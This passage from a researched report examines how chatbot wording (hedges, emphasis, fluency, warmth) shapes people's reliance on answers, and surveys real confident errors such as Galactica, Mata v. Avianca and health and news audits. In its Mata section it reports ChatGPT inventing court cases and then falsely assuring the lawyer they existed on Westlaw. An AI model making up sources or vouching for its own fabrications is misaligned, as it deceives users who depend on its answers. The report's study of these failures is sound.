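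The impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. The difference between the impersonal and first-person hedges could itself be due to chance, so this does not prove that first-person doubt works better. If the difference is real, doubt expressed in an authoritative style would be less effective, because that style avoids the first person and would use phrases like "It's not clear".

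Kim and colleagues note that marketing researchers found first-person hedges such as "I feel like" more persuasive than impersonal ones such as "It feels like". The two findings are compatible if the first person strengthens whatever a message conveys, whether a recommendation or a doubt. In its design guidance, Microsoft presents Kim and colleagues' first-person hedges as an example to follow, but warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with users.

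### Emphatic, plain and hedged answers

Other experiments show readers only the opening words of an answer, so the answers don't differ in length or argument. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues used a trivia task to measure how often people chose to rely on answers introduced by different phrases.

| Phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I'm not completely sure, maybe it's | 0% |
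| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I am sure it's | 84% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, as they would be with 25 judgments per phrase. Small differences therefore mean little, such as the four points between "I'm sure it's" (88%) and "I am sure it's" (84%). But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise.

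Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, used a similar task to compare English with French, German and Japanese. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each comparison. Each participant answered 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. For each question, participants saw only the start of a model's response, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the response or look up the answer.

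The researchers multiplied the share of emphatic answers that people relied on by the share of the models' emphatic answers that were wrong. They call the product the overreliance risk:

| Language | Reliance on emphatic answers | GPT-4o's emphatic answers that were wrong | Risk with GPT-4o | Risk with Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7% | 25% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 9% | 34% |
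| German | 62% | 15% | 10% | 48% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 12% | 55% |

Relying on an emphatic answer can be reasonable. About 89% of GPT-4o's emphatic answers in English were right, so someone who relied on 66% of them was arguably being cautious. "Overreliance" fits the smaller Llama model in Japanese much better, since about 70% of its emphatic answers were wrong and people relied on 79% of such answers. Multiplying the error rate by the reliance rate gives a rough estimate, because the error rates are for translated MMLU questions and the reliance rates are for geography questions.

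GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese than in English, and most of its Japanese phrases expressed weak certainty. But the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English, which reduced the protection the extra hedging gave them. Rathi and colleagues suggest that hedges are so common in Japanese that readers attach less meaning to them. Translating English hedges word for word could therefore change how confident an answer sounds to readers.

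Rathi and colleagues had to ask the models to express certainty, since chat models seldom do so unprompted. Earlier work they cite found that people rely on plain answers such as "The answer is…" even more than on emphatic ones, so leaving out hedges is enough for a model to be believed.

### Fluency and format

Readers seem to depend more on fluency when they have a lot to check. In one study, people evaluated model outputs over several rounds. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed errors as credible.

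The look of an authoritative source may matter less than its prose. When researchers presented text in several interfaces, including one that resembled Wikipedia, readers found it about equally credible in all of them. They rated text by a language model as clearer and more engaging than text by people, but no more competent or trustworthy. A clear style therefore doesn't always raise trust, at least when readers compare it with competent human writing.

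### Warmth and conversation

Fluency can make a chatbot seem competent, and warmth can make it seem likable. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested a conversational style with 477 people, who believed they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one prompt and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational, according to McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, written for Penn State University.

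Liao and Sundar suggest that a conversational style weakens the assumption that machines lack human intuition. A chatbot could also gain trust by sounding authoritative, like a textbook, but that style is impersonal and would work in a different way. Their experiment tested only the conversational style.

Dutch researchers also found that people searching for information relied more on a warm chatbot, agreeing more often with its incorrect answers. *Can you imagine?* (Bernhard, Brendel and Lichtenberg, 2025), an online experiment on customer service, found that hallucinations lowered satisfaction less when the chatbot seemed more human. The smaller drop in satisfaction doesn't show that customers believed the chatbot, because they may have noticed an error and forgiven it.

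Friendly wording does not always make people more gullible. *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, reports, as its title indicates, that people taking a difficult quiz were less susceptible to a chatbot's errors when it was polite. Politeness can include modest phrases that leave room for disagreement, while a warm or chatty style may discourage disagreement. The experiments will be hard to compare until researchers define these styles more precisely and vary them one at a time.

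### Confidence that readers supply themselves

Readers may also attribute confidence to a machine that has expressed none. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments with 52 to 113 participants each (506 in total). Participants watched a person or an AI system make choices, such as judging what was in an image, and rated how confident the person or system seemed in each choice.

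Colombatto and Fleming found that people thought an AI was more confident than a person even when the two behaved identically. This was true for both visual judgments and general knowledge, but the difference was smaller for recognizing emotions, where people may expect less of a machine. Changing what participants believed about the AI's abilities also changed how confident it seemed.

Participants also attributed more confidence to quick choices and to choices that seemed easy, according to a Ukrainian news report on the work, Ракурс's *Люди переоцінюють надійність відповідей штучного інтелекту*. Speed is a reasonable cue with people, who tend to hesitate when unsure, but it is less useful with a chat model, which can produce an invented birthday as quickly as a real one.

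The participants judged choices rather than written answers, so these experiments do not measure the effect of wording, but they suggest why an unhedged sentence from a chatbot can seem so certain. If the sentence doesn't indicate how confident the chatbot is, a reader who already thinks the chatbot is capable may assume it is confident. The same sentence could then seem less certain to a reader who had recently noticed the chatbot make an error.

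### Disclaimers and fact-checking buttons

Many chatbots come with a general notice that they can make mistakes. In a 2026 experiment on how people perceive a chatbot that gives information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, a disclaimer had no significant effect. The experiment may have missed a small effect, and a more prominent notice might work better.

Liao and Sundar's experiment with the health assistant also tested warnings. Some participants saw a small icon indicating that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button for checking whether evidence supported the reply. One group could choose whether to click it, and another had to. The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button.

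Nearly half of the people who had the option to check used it, but they may have been more skeptical to begin with. The compulsory check is therefore the better test of whether checking itself changes people's minds. In the Dutch study, whether people checked an answer depended mainly on the person, since some always checked and others never did. An optional button may therefore mostly help people who would have been careful anyway.

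Every participant in the health experiment received false information, so lower trust was always an improvement, and the experiment can't show whether the button would also have made people doubt true answers. A general disclaimer has the same weakness as a hedge on every sentence, because it doesn't show readers which answers are wrong.

### What hedging costs

A hedge lowers readers' trust in right answers as well as wrong ones. How much harm this does depends on which answers the model hedges. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and starts each with either "I am sure it's" or "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Suppose also that readers behave as they did in Zhou and colleagues' trivia task, relying on 84% of answers with the first phrase and 4% of those with the second, and looking up the rest.

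| Answers with "not sure" | Right answers relied on | Wrong answers relied on | Answers looked up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 17 | 16 |
| 50 chosen at random (40 right) | 35 | 9 | 56 |
| The 30 most doubtful (15 right) | 55 | 5 | 40 |

When a model hedges at random, readers pass over four right answers for every error they avoid. When it hedges only its most doubtful answers, they pass over one right answer for every error they avoid. In both cases, readers who look up the hedged answers lose only time, but those who can't or won't look them up miss the right answers.

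In the models that Rathi and colleagues tested, the strength of the wording was a weak guide to accuracy. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it used emphatic phrases than when it used weaker ones, and the two Llama models showed no significant difference. Giving little weight to such a model's hedges, as readers of Japanese tended to do, may therefore be less harmful than the term "overreliance" implies.

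Accurate signals of confidence don't necessarily reduce people's overall trust in a system. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment with a music recommendation system in which accurate signals increased trust the most without encouraging overreliance. Some people may still have relied on the system too little.

The strength of a hedge also affects how much people rely on an answer. In the trivia task, they relied on 68% of the answers that began with "I'm fairly sure it's", but on almost none that began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Models don't always choose a hedge that matches their confidence. GPT-5 wrote "not completely sure" in its answer about the television series *Lost* despite high internal confidence, and nobody in the trivia task relied on an answer that began with "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's".

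## Records of confident errors in real use

The participants in these experiments had little to lose by believing a chatbot, but lawyers, patients and news readers can lose much more. Court records and audits document false answers that deployed systems have given. Most describe the tone of the answers, but few measure it.

### Galactica

On 15 November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Meta opened a public demo of a language model called Galactica. Meta had trained it on about 48 million scientific papers, textbooks, encyclopaedia entries and similar texts, and presented it as a tool for summarizing research and writing reference articles. The training text had special markers around citations, so the model learned to predict a reference wherever a scientist would give one.

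Users of Meta's Galactica demo soon posted false articles that it had written in correct scholarly form, including a history of bears in space. Galactica also made up papers and attributed them to real researchers. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked it about subjects he knew and found the replies wrong or biased, but authoritative in tone. Meta took the demo down after three days. The demo's website had warned from the start that the text could look authentic and highly confident but still be subtly wrong.

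The episode cannot be used to estimate an error rate, because users posted the most striking failures. Black and other critics described the tone but did not measure it.

### Mata v. Avianca

The best-documented case of invented references comes from a personal injury claim in New York. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty with a two-year time limit. His lawyers wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had suspended that limit.

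Castel (2023), the judge in the case, described what happened next in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*. He had the lawyers' sworn statements, their testimony and the full history of the prompts. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had always practiced in state courts, and his firm's legal database had limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and believed was "a super search engine".

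Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit. ChatGPT replied that the answer depends on the country where the lawsuit is filed, but then stated that the limit is paused, citing no cases. Schwartz then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and "more cases", and ChatGPT made them up. In the prompts that Castel quotes, Schwartz never asked whether such cases existed.

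One of the invented cases was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. It had a docket number, a citation in the standard format and a panel of three real judges. A specialist could have spotted the problems, since one of the judges sits on a different court and the legal analysis is, in Castel's word, "gibberish". The opinion starts with a lawsuit over a man's death, which becomes a complaint by a passenger who lost his seat to overbooking. It also quotes decisions that do not exist. Another invented case, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as a precedent. Invented details can fit together in a short biography, but these did not over several pages of legal argument.

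Schwartz later listed the features that had made the cases look reliable, including the captions, the judges' names, the detailed facts and the analysis that "sounded authentic". His account is rare first-hand testimony about the effect of an authoritative style, but he was facing sanctions and had good reason to blame the software.

### What ChatGPT replied about its own cases

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It said that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. When he asked whether the other cases were fake, it said they were real too. ChatGPT had not searched those databases for either reply, so the replies added no evidence to the original answers. They are consistent with the later finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that chat models place more confidence in answers that appear as their own.

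It is much less clear that these assurances misled anyone, because Schwartz gave two accounts of them. In May 2023, he said ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", which suggested that he had asked before filing the cases or sending the court copies of them. In June, he said he had asked only after Castel threatened sanctions, when he already suspected that *Varghese* was fake, and that the reply confirmed his suspicion. If the June account is true, the assurances came too late to influence either filing. Castel treated the conflicting accounts as evidence of bad faith.

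The lawyers had other warnings. Two weeks after they cited the cases, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of them. Schwartz looked for *Varghese*, failed to find it and kept silent. When Castel ordered copies of the decisions, the lawyers submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and found that they had consciously avoided learning the truth. He said the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem when Avianca first raised it.

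The case shows that ChatGPT invented court decisions and then affirmed that they were real, but confident wording explains only part of the harm. Judge Castel quotes the replies but does not measure how certain they sounded.

### How many court cases there are

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, collects court decisions from around the world that deal with AI-generated falsehoods. It includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, and some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. By 10 October 2026 the list had reached 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), which sells legal data. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) gives two earlier totals.

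| Date | Cases on the list | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | – |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The list grew faster in 2026 than in 2025, but its growth did not speed up during 2026. The number of new cases may even be falling. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports research that found fewer court cases worldwide in both the second and the third quarter of 2026. The list can keep growing steadily while new cases decline if its editor is still adding older decisions. The most recent quarters may also look low because some of their decisions have not been found yet.

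Better detection could account for some of the earlier rise. eDiscovery Today doubts this because nobody has found large numbers of cases from 2023 and 2024. But the list records what courts write about, and courts seldom recheck the citations in closed cases. If judges and opposing lawyers became more alert, the list would gain new decisions but few from earlier years.

The total includes many cases in which no lawyer was punished. In 885 of the US cases, the party was representing itself, and 587 involved a lawyer. By Vaquill's count, the list records a professional sanction in 116 of those 587. The list names the AI tool in only 117 of them, and about half of these mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, so the list cannot show which models invent the most citations. None of the fields that Vaquill describes records how the tool worded its answer.

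The British list *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) needs even more care because it counts confirmed, suspected and disputed errors together. Lee also warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI. People representing themselves account for 64% of the entries, but Lee notes that the figures don't show which group makes errors more often.

Some errors are harder to catch than those in *Mata*. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* summarizes an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors. Fabricated citations made up 53% of them, descriptions that misrepresented a real case 26%, and false quotations 20%. Searching for the case name exposes a fabricated citation, but someone has to read a real decision to notice that it does not support the claim.

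### News and search answers

Audits can give an error rate because they check every answer to a fixed set of questions, whereas court lists include only errors that somebody noticed.

In March 2025, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published a test of eight AI search tools. They took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked it to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. This made 1,600 queries in all. They chose excerpts that, when pasted into an ordinary Google search, returned the source in the first three results.

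The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, 37%, and Grok 3 the highest, 94%. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok identified more articles correctly than the free versions but also gave more wrong answers, because they declined less often. AA-Omniscience shows the same trade-off between declining and guessing.

This audit counted signs of doubt, such as "it's possible" or saying that the tool could not find the exact article. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 replies, and it never declined to answer. Even if all 15 of those replies were wrong, 119 of the 134 wrong answers (89%) gave the reader no warning. Counting hedges is a crude measure of tone, but it provides evidence for a claim about wording that most other audits make without evidence.

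In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published a larger study on news questions. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They checked whether the answers were accurate, cited their sources properly, separated opinion from fact and gave enough context.

"News Integrity in AI Assistants", a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, found at least one significant problem in 45% of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. This figure includes problems other than false claims. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31% of the answers, and major accuracy problems affected 20%. Some answers named Pope Francis as the current pope after his death. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in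 76% of its answers, mostly with sourcing.

The assistants in the study declined to answer only about one question in 200, yet a fifth of their answers had major accuracy problems. This suggests overconfidence, but the study did not score how certain the answers sounded, and an assistant can answer a question while admitting doubt. The judges had expertise, but they also had a stake in the result because they worked for organizations whose reporting the assistants were using.

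Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, on subjects including AI-generated images, wars and quarrels in the royal family. Several models repeated misinformation, both before and after Full Fact published articles on the claims. Before a correction exists, a model may find only the false claim and should respond that it cannot confirm the claim. Afterward, a model with a search tool could find the correction, so a false answer means that the model did not find the correction, did not use it or gave more weight to other sources.

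### Health questions

The best-known health audit is *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. According to BMJ Group's summary, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the researchers asked five chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok) 50 questions each in February 2025. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance.

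The researchers rated 49.6% of the 250 answers as problematic, about 30% somewhat and 20% highly so. They called an answer problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or harm. They scored both accuracy and completeness, and checked for false balance between scientific and unscientific claims. An answer could therefore be problematic without containing a false statement, so 49.6% is not a hallucination rate.

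Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. Closed questions, which often had a single right answer, were answered better. The benchmarks described earlier mostly use short questions with one answer, so they may miss the kind of request that goes wrong most often.

In a qualitative description, BMJ Group reports that the answers were consistently confident and had few caveats. The chatbots declined only two of the 250 questions, and both refusals came from Meta AI. A standard readability formula rated the answers as difficult and suited to a college graduate. Dense, academic prose is part of an authoritative style, but a readability score doesn't measure how certain the prose sounds.

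The references looked more reliable than they were. No chatbot gave a fully accurate list, and the average completeness score was 40%.

The researchers wrote the questions to push the models toward misinformation and acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the problem. The models are also old. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested four newer ones with 11 questions each about an injury to the cartilage and ligaments of the wrist. Eight of the 44 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made no such errors, and no answer met the criterion for potentially harmful advice.

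These results look much better than those of the *BMJ Open* audit, but they don't measure progress since then, because these questions were ordinary rather than adversarial and "inaccurate or misleading" is a different standard from "problematic". The sample is also small. A model that errs in 20% of its answers would have about a 9% chance of answering all 11 questions without an error.

Newer models still invent references. In 2023, *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* found that ChatGPT had fabricated 47% of its medical references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* tested three later models on questions about a common skin condition. The share of fabricated references ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude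 Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. This may be unhelpful to readers who want sources, but it doesn't mislead them about the evidence as an invented reference does.

Few audits compare chatbots with people, but *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* does. On questions about weight-loss surgery, 17.34% of the experts' answers were incorrect, compared with 5.36% of the chatbots'. The scoring also counted an answer as incorrect if it left out key information, which may favor chatbots because they tend to write long answers. Even so, the comparison is useful because a chatbot's error rate means little to a patient who doesn't know the error rate of the alternatives.

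### Why the records give no overall rate

The number of court cases on a list, *C*, depends on three quantities:

$$C = N \times e \times d$$

The number of cases added to Charlotin's list depends on how many court filings people prepare with AI, what share of them still contain invented material when they reach the court, and what share of those a court notices and writes about. The list gives only the product of these three numbers. If the use of AI doubled and the error rate halved, the list would grow at the same speed as before. An increase of 150 cases a month could be 1.5% of 10,000 filings or 0.0015% of 10 million.

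Auditors can calculate an error rate because they know how many questions they asked, but their questions may differ from those users ask. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of cases even though they look up documents before answering. These rates don't show how many false citations reach a court, because lawyers ask different questions and many of them check the answers.

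Case reports also leave the cause uncertain. Three hikers in California used Gemini to plan a climb of Mount Shasta. The ascent should have taken eight hours, but they had to be rescued after a night in a canyon. The county sheriff blamed Gemini for advising them to take far too little food and water. But Financial Express points out that it is unclear how much of the trouble came from the chatbot and how much from the hikers. They reached the summit at 7 pm and tried to go down in the dark, and better advice about supplies would not have changed that decision.

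The harm a false answer does depends largely on who checks it and when. In *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers questioned the fake cases within two weeks, before the court could rely on them. Later, the lawyers defending Schwartz and his firm mistakenly included three of the fake cases in a brief's table of authorities, then caught and corrected the error.

False claims in a judge's order are more dangerous because the order takes effect at once. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a temporary order by a federal judge in Mississippi that blocked a state law on teaching about diversity. A law clerk had used an AI tool, and the order cited a nonexistent decision, quoted made-up passages from the law and included statements by fictitious people. The judge called the errors "clerical". In October 2026, an appeals court threw out a later injunction and assigned the case to another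 judge. The appeal record shows what the AI tool got wrong but, as with most of the cases on these lists, not whether the tool gave the clerk any sign of doubt.
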